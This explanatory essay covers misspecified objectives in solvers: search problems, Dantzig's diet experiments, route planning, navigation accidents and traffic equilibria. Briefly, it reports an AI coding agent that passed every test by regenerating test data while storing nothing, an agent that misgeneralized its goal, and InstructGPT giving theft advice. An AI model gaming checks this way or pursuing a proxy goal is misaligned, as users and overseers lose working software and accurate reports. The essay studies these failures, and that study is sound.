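# The gap between a designer's intent and the objective given to an automated solver

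## What a solver is given

An automated solver is a program that searches a set of possible answers for the one that scores best on a given formula. Route planners contain one, and so does the software that rosters airline crews. The formula, called the objective, is meant to express the intent of the designer or user, which is what they want, including anything they would mention only if asked. *State Spaces*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines a search problem as including a goal and a standard of quality. The definition assumes that whoever poses the problem knows both, but people often don't. Drivers enter a destination in a map application but are seldom asked what would make one road better than another. Since the solver works from the objective alone, anything the designer meant but did not write down has no influence on the answer.

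In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The factory's owner could go bankrupt making bottles that can't be sold before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

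Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes his argument that a machine is not a genie and that the intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, "as specified in advance". This probably doesn't help the factory owner, because the objective he specified in advance was to make as many bottles as possible.

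### The parts of a search problem

A search problem suits tasks that consist of a sequence of steps. A state is a description of the situation, full enough to predict what each action will do and to tell whether the job is over. *State Spaces* lists six parts:

- a set of states
- one state that serves as the start
- the actions available in each state
- a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state
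- a goal test, true of some states and false of the others
- a criterion of quality, often a cost for each action, with the lowest total winning

*Graph Searching*, from an older edition of the textbook, gives a small example. A delivery robot must get from a location called o103 to one called r123. The states are locations, the actions are moves between neighbouring locations, and only r123 passes the goal test. Three paths lead to r123, and they differ only in how they reach o109. From there, all three go through o119 and o123 to r123, in moves that cost 16, 9 and 4. One path goes directly from o103 to o109 at a cost of 12, and the other two go through b3 and b4. The direct path costs 12 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 41. Neither of the others costs less, so a solver that minimises cost can return the direct path.

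A problem includes only what its states describe. *State Spaces* gives the example of a robot that delivers parcels, and lists details the states omit, such as the charge in the battery, whether a parcel is fragile or damaged, and the colour of the floor. Omitting the floor's colour is harmless, but omitting damage means that a crushed parcel at the right address passes the goal test just as an intact one does. If the quickest way to deliver parcels is also the roughest, a solver looking for the quickest plan will choose it.

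Every description is incomplete, but an omission is a misspecification only if it creates a difference between intent and the written objective or constraints that can change which answer is best. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, similarly notes that whether a gap in the specification is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available.

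### The parts of an optimisation model

Other problems involve choosing quantities rather than steps. An optimisation model has decision variables (the quantities the solver may set), an objective to minimise or maximise, and constraints (conditions every acceptable answer must meet, whatever its score). An objective to minimise is also called a cost function.

The classic example is the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest set of foods that meets a list of nutritional requirements. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* works through a version with three foods.

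| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 |
| Milk | $0.23 | 500 | 121 |
| Bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 |

Write c, m and b for the daily servings of corn, milk and bread. The model is then:

- minimise 0.18c + 0.23m + 0.05b
- with calories, 72c + 121m + 65b, between 2,000 and 2,250
- with vitamin A, 107c + 500m, between 5,000 and 50,000
- and with c, m and b each between 0 and 10

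A thousand calories cost about 77 cents from bread, $1.90 from milk and $2.50 from corn. The cheapest menu therefore has the maximum ten servings each of bread and milk, which provide 1,860 calories, and 1.94 servings of corn for the remaining 140. It costs $3.15, and its vitamin A content is 5,208, just over the minimum.

Few people would want ten glasses of milk and ten slices of bread in a day, and NEOS Guide warns that the nutritional requirements don't account for taste or variety. The limit of ten servings comes from common sense about how much bread a person will eat, not from nutrition, and it affects the solution only because someone wrote it down. When NEOS Guide raises the limit for milk and bread to eleven, corn disappears from the menu and the cost falls to $2.99.

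### What "optimal" guarantees

An answer x* is optimal for a cost function when cost(x*) ≤ cost(x) for every x that the constraints allow. For the robot, no path from o103 to r123 has a cost below 41. For the diet, no mixture of the three foods within the limits costs less than $3.15. Both statements use the model's cost formula to compare the answer with the others the model allows, without reference to what the designer intended.

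A better solver cannot correct a wrong objective. Suppose someone has just mopped the floor between o103 and o109, and the person who sent the robot wanted it to avoid the wet floor but didn't specify that. A solver that returns the first path it finds may happen to send the robot around through b3, but an exact solver will always send it across the wet floor.

*Designing Agents*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes a robot whose owner tells it to take all the trash to the garbage can. Carrying everything in the building to the garbage can would satisfy the instruction, and might be the only way to guarantee that no trash remains. The section also covers standards weaker than optimality. A satisficing answer is good enough, and an approximately optimal one comes within, say, 10% of the best possible score. These standards save computing time but don't change the solver's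 objective.

The diet problem gives one measure of how much a perfect solver can improve on a good estimate. In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate of the cheapest adequate diet from a list of 77 foods. He had no exact method and worked by shrewd elimination, arriving at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. Two years later a team at the US National Bureau of Standards used the same data to test the new simplex method, which finds the true optimum. George Dantzig, who invented the method, recounts in *The Diet Problem* (1990) that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on the problem and got $39.69. The improvement was 24 cents a year, or 0.6%.

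Professional dieticians, meanwhile, were recommending low-cost diets at two or three times Stigler's figure because they allowed for palatability, variety and the prestige of various foods. Stigler knew that his formula included none of these. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his caveat that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". The solving method accounted for the 24-cent difference, but no amount of calculation with those equations could have found the much larger one, which came from what people want in a diet.

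Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe a two-step approach called define-optimise, in which one first specifies an objective that captures what people want and then optimises it. Better optimisation does not bring the objective closer to what people want. Checking the objective is also a separate task, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls validation and summarises as asking whether one has built the right system.

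### Four sources of a bad result

A wrong objective is not the only cause of bad answers, and Dantzig ran into a different one first. In the early 1950s, after a doctor advised him to lose weight, Dantzig wrote a diet model for himself with more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. This time the objective was to feel as full as possible. No table lists fullness, so Dantzig used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. This measure is a proxy, a computable quantity used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly.

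The first menu was odd but edible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data listed vinegar as a weak acid and wrongly gave it no water content, so every gallon counted in full toward how filling the menu was. Correcting the water content would have removed the reason to include vinegar, but Dantzig fixed the problem more quickly by deciding that vinegar wasn't a food.

The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out. He asked the doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, and the doctor answered that most people have enough sense not to eat too much. The problem was a constraint so familiar that nobody had written it down, so correcting the food tables would not have helped. Dantzig added a limit of three cubes. The next menu had two pounds of bran a day, and after he limited bran, the one after that had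 two pounds of molasses. Dantzig's wife, Anne, then used the workable ideas from the printouts to make up a diet herself, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it.

The vinegar and the bouillon look like the same kind of mistake on the printed menu, but they need entirely different repairs. Stigler's extra 24 cents came from his method, which stopped short of the best answer. He had posed the problem he intended and took the data as given.

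Software engineers who work with AI coding agents draw a similar distinction. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates a requirement gap, between what people want and the requirements they record, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. In the paper's example, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that stores data under names and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test, but the new version stored nothing. It regenerated the test data on the fly, which was possible because the data followed a predictable pattern.

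Both gaps were open at once. No requirement stated that the store must keep what its clients give it (the researchers admit that they hadn't thought to write this down either), and the test data did not resemble real data. More realistic tests would still have left the requirement unwritten. Krentsel and colleagues add an evaluation gap, which opens when a checker passes a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions. A formal proof can close this third gap, but it cannot show that the requirements match what anyone wanted or that the assumed conditions match real ones.

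The fourth source arises only when the system learns. A route planner uses its cost function every time it plans, whereas a training procedure uses the objective to select a program that then usually runs without it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and penalised for wrong visits. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and following it worked well. The researchers then substituted a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, still steering competently round the obstacles but accumulating penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The reward was correct, but throughout training the agent had earned the same score for following the partner as for visiting the spheres in order, and it had learned to follow the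 partner.

This example arose in an existing system, which gives it some weight as evidence. The researchers built many of the paper's other examples to show the effect, and Shah and colleagues say plainly that these provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

To keep such cases apart, Shah and colleagues borrow a distinction between three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, their "wishes". The design objective is the "blueprint", the formula they use to build the system. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Dantzig's ideal objective was a tolerable diet that made him lose weight, and his design objective was dry weight under a calorie ceiling. For the agent among the spheres, the ideal and design objectives agreed, but the revealed objective was to follow the partner.

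A wrong objective is thus a gap between the ideal and design specifications, which researchers also call outer misalignment. A wrongly learned goal is a gap between the design and revealed specifications, or inner misalignment. The other two sources fit less neatly. Kenton and colleagues include the agent's training environment in the "specification", so by their definition bad data about the world also creates a gap between the ideal and design specifications. The narrower usage, which applies "misspecification" only to the objective and constraints, is more helpful for fixing problems, because correcting a false entry in a food table is different work from adding a missing salt limit.

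A solver that stops short of its objective shows a gap between the design and revealed specifications, but it isn't necessarily pursuing a different goal. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a failure of competence, which usually does less harm than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

For learned systems Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the shortfall further. They compare the trained model's score on the written objective with the best score any function could get, and split the difference into three errors:

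shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the best function may lie outside those the model can represent. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample, and optimisation error comes from ending the search before it reaches the best model for that sample. Maier and colleagues single out estimation error because a sample in effect changes the objective. A vision model that has seen insects mostly on leaves may learn to treat leaves as a sign of insects. They treat misspecification separately, and it would remain if all three errors were zero.

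They conclude, correctly, that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective. This result is weaker than it sounds, since Stigler's diet failed by the same standard for costing 24 cents more than the minimum. The harm depends mostly on whether the error is small and scattered or adds up to a coherent goal of its own, which the result does not establish.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises tracing an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or a combination of these before blaming the objective. Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to identify the cause. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training contained few such questions, it may have learned to be informative even when it shouldn't be, and the failure was in learning.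 But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred this kind of reply, in which case the model did what its objective rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been split, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

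## Planning a route for one driver

Route planning for a single driver is the simplest case of the gap between intent and objective, because only one person's wishes count, even if the route affects other people. The planner uses a network of junctions joined by road segments. Each segment has a weight, usually its travel time, and the driver supplies a start and a destination.

### Adding up segments

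As with the delivery robot's paths, the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its segments. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method for finding the lowest-cost route, keeps a list of junctions with the cost of reaching each. The list starts with only the driver's location, at cost zero. The algorithm repeatedly takes the lowest-cost junction off the list, follows every road out of it, and adds the junction at the end of each segment to the list, with that segment's cost included in the total. The search ends when the destination comes off the list. Every junction still on the list costs at least as much to reach, and no segment has a negative cost, so no lower-cost route can turn up later.

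The method is fast because it discards many routes without working them out in full. Suppose two ways of reaching the same junction take 10 and 12 minutes. Any road onward adds the same number of minutes to both, so the 12-minute way will always be 2 minutes slower, and the algorithm drops every route that begins with it.

Keeping only the best way to each junction is safe only if the weight of the rest of the trip doesn't depend on how the driver got there. Adding up fixed segment weights guarantees that, but averaging doesn't. Suppose a driver wants the highest average scenery score. One way to a junction is a single segment that scores 8, and another is four segments that score 7 each. The single segment is ahead at the junction, but if the trip then ends with two dull segments that score 1 each, its average falls to about 3.3, while the longer way finishes with 5. An algorithm that had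 dropped the longer way at the junction would return the wrong route. A designer who wants to use the fast method therefore has to turn each wish into segment weights that add up.

### Wishes the application doesn't ask about

Some map applications let drivers avoid highways or tolls, but a driver might also want few side streets, a scenic route, or a route that stays away from a relative's home.

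Side streets are the easiest of these to write down, because map data usually include the class of each road. The solver can minimize travel time plus w times the minutes spent on side streets, where w is the extra driving time the driver would accept to avoid one minute on them. A ban would leave no route for anyone who lives on a side street.

To include scenery, the designer has to score every road segment for it and decide how much weight it gets. The formula has to add a penalty for dull roads rather than subtract a bonus for pretty ones, because a large enough bonus would make a segment's total negative, and driving in circles around a park would then improve the route's score.

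Avoiding the relative's home requires an address that the planner doesn't have, and the right way to avoid it depends on the driver's reason. A driver who mustn't be seen needs a constraint that removes every road segment in view of the house. For a driver who just finds the street unpleasant, a penalty that fades with distance is enough. In *Map2Route*, Bao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of penalty for indoor robots that follow written instructions. At d metres from the thing to avoid, the penalty is exp(−d/1.5), which is 1 at the thing itself and about 0.14 three metres away. They multiply it by 96, a weight they tuned on a small practice set and then fixed, so every instruction to stay far from something has the same force, whatever the reason for it.

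Drivers can also force a route by adding a stop, but a driver who clicks on a town may want either to take the road that goes past it or to go to that exact spot. In the first case, the route must include some segment of that road. In the second, it must include one particular junction. If the solver is given the second constraint when the driver meant the first, it will take the driver off the highway, into the town centre and back out again, and changing the weights won't fix this.

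### A price or a limit

Suppose a driver who dislikes side streets can take any of three routes. The last three columns give each route's score, which is total minutes plus w times side-street minutes, for three values of w.

| Route | Total minutes | Side-street minutes | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 8 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| Mixed | 25 | 5 | 27.5 | 30 | 35 |
| Main roads | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

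No value of w selects the mixed route, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise. It beats the direct route only if 25 + 5w < 20 + 8w, which requires w above 5/3, and it beats the main roads only if 25 + 5w < 28, which requires w below 0.6. The direct route wins when w is below 1, and the main roads win when w is above 1. At exactly 1 they tie, with the mixed route two minutes behind.

Switching from the direct route to the mixed one adds five minutes to the trip and avoids three minutes of side streets, or 1.67 extra minutes for each minute avoided. Switching from the mixed route to the main roads adds three minutes and avoids five, or 0.6 for each. A driver willing to accept 1.67 extra minutes to avoid a minute of side streets will also accept 0.6, and so will go all the way to the main roads.

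The rule "at most 5 minutes on side streets, then fastest" selects the mixed route. It excludes the direct route, and the mixed route takes 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the other remaining route.

The right formula depends on the driver. A weight on side-street minutes suits someone who finds each one mildly annoying and would drive a little longer to avoid it. For that person, the mixed route is a poor choice. A learner who can cope with only about five minutes of parked cars and tight corners needs a limit. The difference matters more when conditions change. If the mixed route closes and flooding slows the main roads to 60 minutes, the limit forces an hour's drive to avoid eight minutes of side streets. With a weight of 2, the direct route scores 36 and the main roads score 60, so the driver takes the direct route.

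"I'd rather avoid side streets" could mean either of these, and people rarely say which. Applying the preference afterwards doesn't always help. *ChatPlanner* (Yang, Xue and Chen, 2026) points out that commercial planners for public transport often use preferences only to re-order routes they have already found. If a weighted sum produced the list, the mixed route isn't on it, and re-ordering can't add it.

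### Requests in plain language

Google Maps now has a feature called Ask Maps that takes questions in simple language about a destination or anything on the way (Singh, 2026, *Google Maps has an AI road trip planner*). *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026) announced help with planning road trips and tips about routes. Software that turns such requests into routes has to decide whether to weigh each wish against other goals or treat it as a limit the route must meet, and recent research systems mostly apply the same rule to every user.

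*Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (Zhe, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to give each of the user's wishes a weight. The weight is 0 if the user didn't mention the wish, 0.5 if it seems moderate and 1 if it seems strong, and the system treats a 1 as a hard constraint. But how strong a wish seems is a poor guide to whether it is a hard constraint. Someone who loves scenery may still give up some of it to save time, while someone who mentions in passing that their van is three metres high can't take a route under a lower bridge.

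Zhe and colleagues tested the system on 100 artificial requests. It extracted constraints such as "avoid toll roads" perfectly, with an F1 score of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed and false items), but scored only 0.79 on preferences. In a demonstration on an artificial map, asking for more scenery cut the route's penalty for lack of scenery from 9.42 to 4.22 and raised its tolls from 1.70 to 7.25. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the driver would pay for scenery, which the request doesn't specify. Asking for more safety didn't change the route. Zhe and colleagues take this to mean that the original route was already the safest, but their figures give the shortest route a slightly lower danger score, 7.41 against 7.54. The original route had lower tolls than the shortest one, so the system may have kept favoring low tolls even though the user had asked for safety.

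Requests that state no preference are also hard to interpret. The language model in Yang and colleagues' system scores four preferences from 0 to 1: accessibility, crowding, safety and sightseeing. When they gave it 30 requests with no stated preference, the scores averaged around 0.5. They therefore set a cut-off of 0.6. Without it, the planner would have acted on preferences that nobody had expressed.

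In *CRAFT*, Elmahallawy and Eldawy (2026) treat every wish as a hard constraint. They would like a later version to rank wishes, since running out of battery is worse than missing a stop. "Avoiding highways" was hard to treat as a hard constraint because some trips in their California data are impossible without a highway, so they counted a route as correct if it used less highway than the ordinary shortest path through the same stops. Depending on the language model, between 155 and 192 of 200 routes passed. About 40% of the routes used no highway, but one used highways for 52% of its length. A driver who fears highways would judge that route very differently from one who finds them boring.

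Studies of these systems differ on how much of the difficulty lies in interpreting the request. Elmahallawy and Eldawy found that their best model extracted every field correctly from 95.5% of requests, and concluded that this step is rarely the bottleneck. By contrast, Bao and colleagues' best method scored 57.9% on hard requirements, against 100% for people, but the same planner reached every target when they supplied the correct interpretation. The wording of the requests probably explains most of this difference. Elmahallawy and Eldawy's California requests came from templates that state miles and battery charge, whereas two experts wrote Bao and colleagues' robot instructions and used descriptions such as the chair nearest the bed in the bedroom with two windows. Both studies count a reading as correct if it matches the researchers' annotation, so neither measures how well a system handles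 wishes that the user left out.

A system can also miss a requirement that the user stated clearly. *LLMAP* (2025) describes a planner in which a language model extracts the stops and preferences and a separate algorithm searches for the route. When Elmahallawy and Eldawy tested the planner, it missed limits on the length of each leg, such as "a pharmacy within 7 miles". It also failed to identify any of the 50 test requests that no route could satisfy as impossible.

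### Wishes about the whole route

"No more than two difficult turns" can't be expressed as a cost for each turn, because a difficult turn is unacceptable only if the driver has already made two. The usual remedy is to include the number of difficult turns so far in the search state. Each junction is replaced by three versions, for arrivals after zero, one or two difficult turns, and the search excludes any move that would make a third. The state must also include the road the driver arrived by, since a turn involves two roads. Costs then add up as before, and Dijkstra's algorithm works on the larger network.

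Variety takes more computation. If a driver wants to see a bit of everything, the value of a stretch of river depends on whether the route has already followed one. The search has to track which kinds of scenery the driver has seen, and with ten kinds there are 2^10, or 1,024, versions of every junction. The order of stops causes a similar problem. Bao and colleagues enforce it separately because summed road weights cannot reliably preserve it.

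Elmahallawy and Eldawy store the current value of quantities such as battery charge with each partial route. They drop a partial route only if another one at the same junction is at least as good on cost and every tracked quantity, and better on at least one. If an electric car can reach a junction after 10 kilometres with 5% of its charge left, or after 12 kilometres with 40%, this rule keeps both partial routes. A rule that ignored the battery would drop the longer one, which might be the only one that gets the driver home.

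The number of partial routes to keep can grow very quickly. Finding the shortest route under a limit on a second total is the constrained shortest-path problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and finding one would also lead to such methods for many other problems that lack one.

For example, a route might have 20 successive choices between a side street and a main road. Suppose the side street saves 1 second at the first choice, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, and each time adds the same amount to the time spent on side streets. None of the 2^20 possible routes, just over a million, beats another on both total travel time and time on side streets, so the search can't discard any.

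Real trips are much easier to plan than this. The last choice in that chain would involve six days on side streets. With a limit of five minutes, counted in whole seconds, no junction needs more than 301 versions. A second limit of the same size raises that to 301 × 301, or 90,601, so combining several wishes adds the most work. On a California network of 1.2 million junctions, Elmahallawy and Eldawy's searches for electric-car routes took a median of about three seconds, or half a second when they explored junctions closer to the destination first. Some searches reached the 15-minute time limit.

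Designers sometimes leave out some of a user's preferences to save computing time. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues keep at most two of a traveller's preferences in the first round of planning. If a traveller cares about safety, crowding and step-free access, that round will leave out at least one of them.

### Scores for beauty and quiet

Road maps don't normally record how beautiful a street is, so Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014), in *The Shortest Path to Happiness*, got scores from votes on photographs. They divided central London into 532 squares, each 200 metres across, and linked every square to its eight neighbours. Visitors to a website saw two street scenes at a time and picked the one that looked more beautiful, quieter or happier. In four months 3,301 people voted on 568 images, and each image's score depended on the share of votes it won. The researchers then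 tried five curves for turning the scores into values for the squares. They chose the cube, which gives a square with twice the score eight times the value, because it improved the routes most, not because anyone had said that beauty works that way.

The researchers wanted routes with the best average ranking, so they couldn't use the simple version of Dijkstra's algorithm. They listed paths from shortest to longest, stopped when further paths brought too little improvement, and took the path with the best average. In effect, the stopping rule sets how far someone will walk for the sake of beauty, but the researchers chose it without asking walkers.

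Quercia and colleagues compared their recommended routes with the shortest paths between 190 pairs of landmarks. The beautiful routes scored 30% higher on beauty and the quiet ones 26% higher on quiet. The recommended routes were on average 12% longer, adding about seven and a half minutes, but about 40% longer for destinations a kilometre away. The method was optimising these same beauty and quiet scores, so the gains mainly show that the search worked.

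Asking people is a better test. Thirty participants rated unlabelled routes from Euston Square to Tate Modern. When asked to imagine wanting a quiet walk, they gave the quiet route a median rating of 3 and the shortest route 1, on a scale where 2 was neutral. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one journey and 30 people. The route chosen for happiness also got a median of 3 for quiet, though participants disagreed more about it. Yet by the website's scores, happy routes across London were on average only 2% quieter than the shortest ones.

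The participants' comments include much that the scores omit. They describe Southampton Row as smelly, Fleet Street as beautiful for its history but one that can be "colourless and busy" at some hours, and the area around St Paul's as lovely at weekends but possibly manic at other times. Some people enjoyed streets full of shops and others dreaded the crowds, so a single score per square can't suit both, however much weight the planner gives it. The scores also leave out whatever lies between the centres of the squares, such as a wide road full of traffic. Voters also judged how quiet a place was from photographs, without hearing it.

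Collecting votes is slow, so Quercia and colleagues also tried predicting beauty from the number of Flickr photos in each square and the emotional words in their tags. The prediction accounted for 31% of the variation in the beauty votes. Londoners were neutral about the resulting route. In Boston, 54 participants gave the route based on Flickr a median rating of 3, compared with 1 for the shortest path, but the researchers had picked the journey with the largest predicted gain.

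### Accidents with navigation devices

Leaving safety out of a route planner's objective can harm a driver far more than leaving out scenery. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected news reports of 158 incidents in which a navigation device played a part. Fifty-two people died in them. The reports gave enough detail to assign a technological cause in about 120 cases. In 64 of these, the map had missing or wrong information about a road, most often its surface, width or the clearance under a bridge. Unclear instructions accounted for 18 cases and problems with route preferences for another 18.

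These numbers don't measure how dangerous navigation devices are, because newspapers favour fatal accidents, 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, and nobody counted the trips that went well. Lin and colleagues add that the devices have probably also saved many lives. The reports are more useful for showing how the failures happened.

One case stemmed almost entirely from the objective. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option on their device, and it directed them onto a little-maintained road in rural Nevada. They were stuck there for 49 days, and the husband died. The road may well have been the shortest, but the couple presumably also wanted one their vehicle could get through. Offering drivers more objectives doesn't solve this by itself. Earlier research had found that everyday users wanted more choice of route, but some people in these reports had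 a choice and weren't warned that one of the options was dangerous.

Other failures need several repairs at once. To keep a truck from hitting a low bridge, the map must include the bridge's height, the planner must have the truck's height, and a constraint must compare the two. Lin and colleagues recommend that planners take account of vehicle type and weather, since a dirt road that is fine for an off-road vehicle in a dry week can trap an ordinary car after rain. The goal can also be wrong. A group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up in Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

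Among incidents where the reports showed whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This is probably partly because people use navigation more when they are away from home. But local drivers can also correct a bad route themselves, because they know which road floods and which bridge is low. One visitor who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area, so she "just thought it was okay".

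## Advising many drivers: side effects of the fastest route

Navigation apps have shown other drivers the shortcuts that locals know. The NZ Herald reported in 2016 that some residential streets in Brookhaven, Georgia, had gained 45,000 cars a day as commuters used apps to find their way to the nearby interstate. Population growth had already overwhelmed the main intersections. Bates Mattison, a city councilman, said the apps hadn't created the traffic but had given drivers options they wouldn't otherwise have known about.

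Each of those drivers may have got the route they wanted. The extra traffic was a side effect, a change that results from carrying out the solution but isn't part of the objective. Economists would also call it an externality, which the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines as a cost or benefit of one person's decision that falls on another who had no say in it. Here the costs fall on residents and other drivers.

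### A thousand drivers and two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip every morning. The main road always takes 20 minutes. The side streets take 10 + x/100 minutes when x drivers use them.

An app that gives each driver the quickest route will send all of them onto the side streets. With 900 cars already there, the trip takes about 19 minutes, compared with 20 on the main road, so the next driver still saves time by joining them. Once all 1,000 drivers use the side streets, that trip also takes 20 minutes, so nobody saves any time.

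This outcome is a user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can get a shorter trip by switching routes. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026) states that, when a whole network is in equilibrium, every route people use between two places costs no more than any other route between them.

The system optimum is the plan with the lowest total driving time. With x drivers on the side streets, the total in minutes is:

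x(10 + x/100) + 20(1,000 − x) = 20,000 − 10x + x²/100

Total travel time is lowest at x = 500. Half the drivers then take 15 minutes and half take 20, which adds up to 17,500 driver-minutes instead of 20,000.

The equilibrium puts too many cars on the side streets because each extra car adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of every other car there. When 500 cars are there, one more adds 5 minutes to the others' combined travel time, which is about what its driver saves by avoiding the main road. After that, each extra car adds more time for the others than its driver saves. The last driver to join saves nothing and adds almost 10 minutes to the others' combined travel time.

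The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. Here it is 20,000/17,500, or about 1.14. If the travel time on every road is a constant plus an amount proportional to traffic, the ratio can't exceed 4/3 on any network. A small change to the example reaches that limit. If the side streets took x/50 minutes, all 1,000 drivers would still end up there at 20 minutes each, for a total of 20,000 driver-minutes. The best plan would have 500 drivers taking 10 minutes and 500 taking 20, for a total of 15,000, so the ratio would be 4/3.

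Paul and colleagues give a limit of about 2.15 for a steeper formula that traffic engineers often use, in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. The ratios they calculated for models of real road networks were much lower, between 1.014 and 1.094 at ordinary demand and at most 1.20 when they shifted demand. If those models are right, drivers who each take their own quickest route usually waste only a few per cent of total driving time, though the ratio leaves out anyone who isn't driving.

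### Counting the residents

Now suppose that each car on the side streets also harms residents through noise, fumes and danger, and that this harm is equivalent to 6 minutes per car. The total becomes 20,000 − 4x + x²/100, which is lowest at x = 200.

| Drivers on side streets | Total driving time | Cost to residents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 18,400 | 1,200 | 19,600 |
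| 500 | 17,500 | 3,000 | 20,500 |
| 800 | 18,400 | 4,800 | 23,200 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 26,000 |

The plan that was best for drivers is now worse than leaving the side streets empty, because drivers save 2,500 minutes but residents lose 3,000. The plans with 200 and 800 drivers have the same total driving time, so a planner that minimised driving time alone would rank them equally, even though the first puts 600 fewer cars outside people's homes.

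The answer depends heavily on the figure of 6 minutes. If the harm each car does to residents is counted as r minutes, the best number of cars is 50 × (10 − r), which is 400 when r is 2 and zero when r is 10. No traffic sensor measures r, and drivers and residents are likely to disagree about it. Designers may also forget to include it. Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses*, report that students who analyse the requirements for a navigation app often focus on its users. They have students add others with an interest in the app, including local residents, public authorities and advertisers.

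### Advice that drivers have a reason to ignore

Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes two goals for a system that advises many drivers. One is to guarantee that nobody will do better by ignoring the advice. The other is to reduce congestion, perhaps by optimising for some global preferences instead of for the drivers. These goals conflict in the example with 1,000 drivers.

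Under the 500-driver plan, anyone sent to the main road takes 20 minutes but could switch to the side streets and take 15.01. If enough people notice, the side streets fill up again. Only the plan that sends all 1,000 drivers onto the side streets gives nobody a reason to switch, which is the definition of a user equilibrium. The textbook proposes balancing traffic so that all the suggested routes take equally long, but here that happens only when all 1,000 drivers take the side streets.

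Taking turns would make the 500-driver plan fairer. A driver who alternated between the two roads would average 17.5 minutes, compared with 20 for everyone at equilibrium. But on every main-road day, that driver could still save 5 minutes by disobeying.

Drivers may follow advice even when ignoring it would save them a little time. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, count advice as obedient if switching would save a driver no more than a set tolerance on average. With a tolerance of 2 minutes, the planner can keep 200 drivers on the main road and 800 on the side streets. This saves 1,600 of the possible 2,500 minutes. The 500-driver plan needs a tolerance of 5 minutes, and the plan that counts residents needs 8. Protecting residents therefore requires drivers to give up more time than reducing congestion does.

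Competition between apps adds another difficulty. Wang and Anastasopoulos model platforms that each minimise the total travel cost of their own users. Suppose two apps have 500 users each, who all follow the advice. Each app will send about 333 of its users onto the side streets, or 667 in all, because its objective includes the delay they cause each other but not the delay they cause the other app's users. If nine equal apps shared the same 1,000 drivers, the total would rise to 900. Even when each app minimises its users' combined travel cost, the result can therefore be close to that of advising each driver separately.

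### Tolls

A toll removes the reason to disobey by charging drivers for the delay they cause others. The standard formula, which Paul and colleagues also use, multiplies the traffic on a road at the system optimum by the extra delay that one more car causes each other driver. For the side streets, the toll is the money equivalent of 500 × 1/100 = 5 minutes. Travel time and toll together are then equivalent to 15 + 5 = 20 minutes, the same as the main road, so nobody gains by leaving the 500-driver plan.

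This toll includes only the delay to other drivers. A city that charged it would get the 500-driver plan, which is worse than closing the side streets if the effect on residents is counted. To get 200 drivers, the toll must be worth 200/100 + 6 = 8 minutes.

Converting minutes into money also assumes that a minute is worth the same to everyone. When it isn't, the side streets go to those who will pay most for a quicker trip. Drivers as a group don't gain from the toll itself. Each driver's travel time and toll still add up to the equivalent of 20 minutes, as before, and the city collects the whole saving of 2,500 driver-minutes as revenue. Whether drivers benefit depends on how the city spends it.

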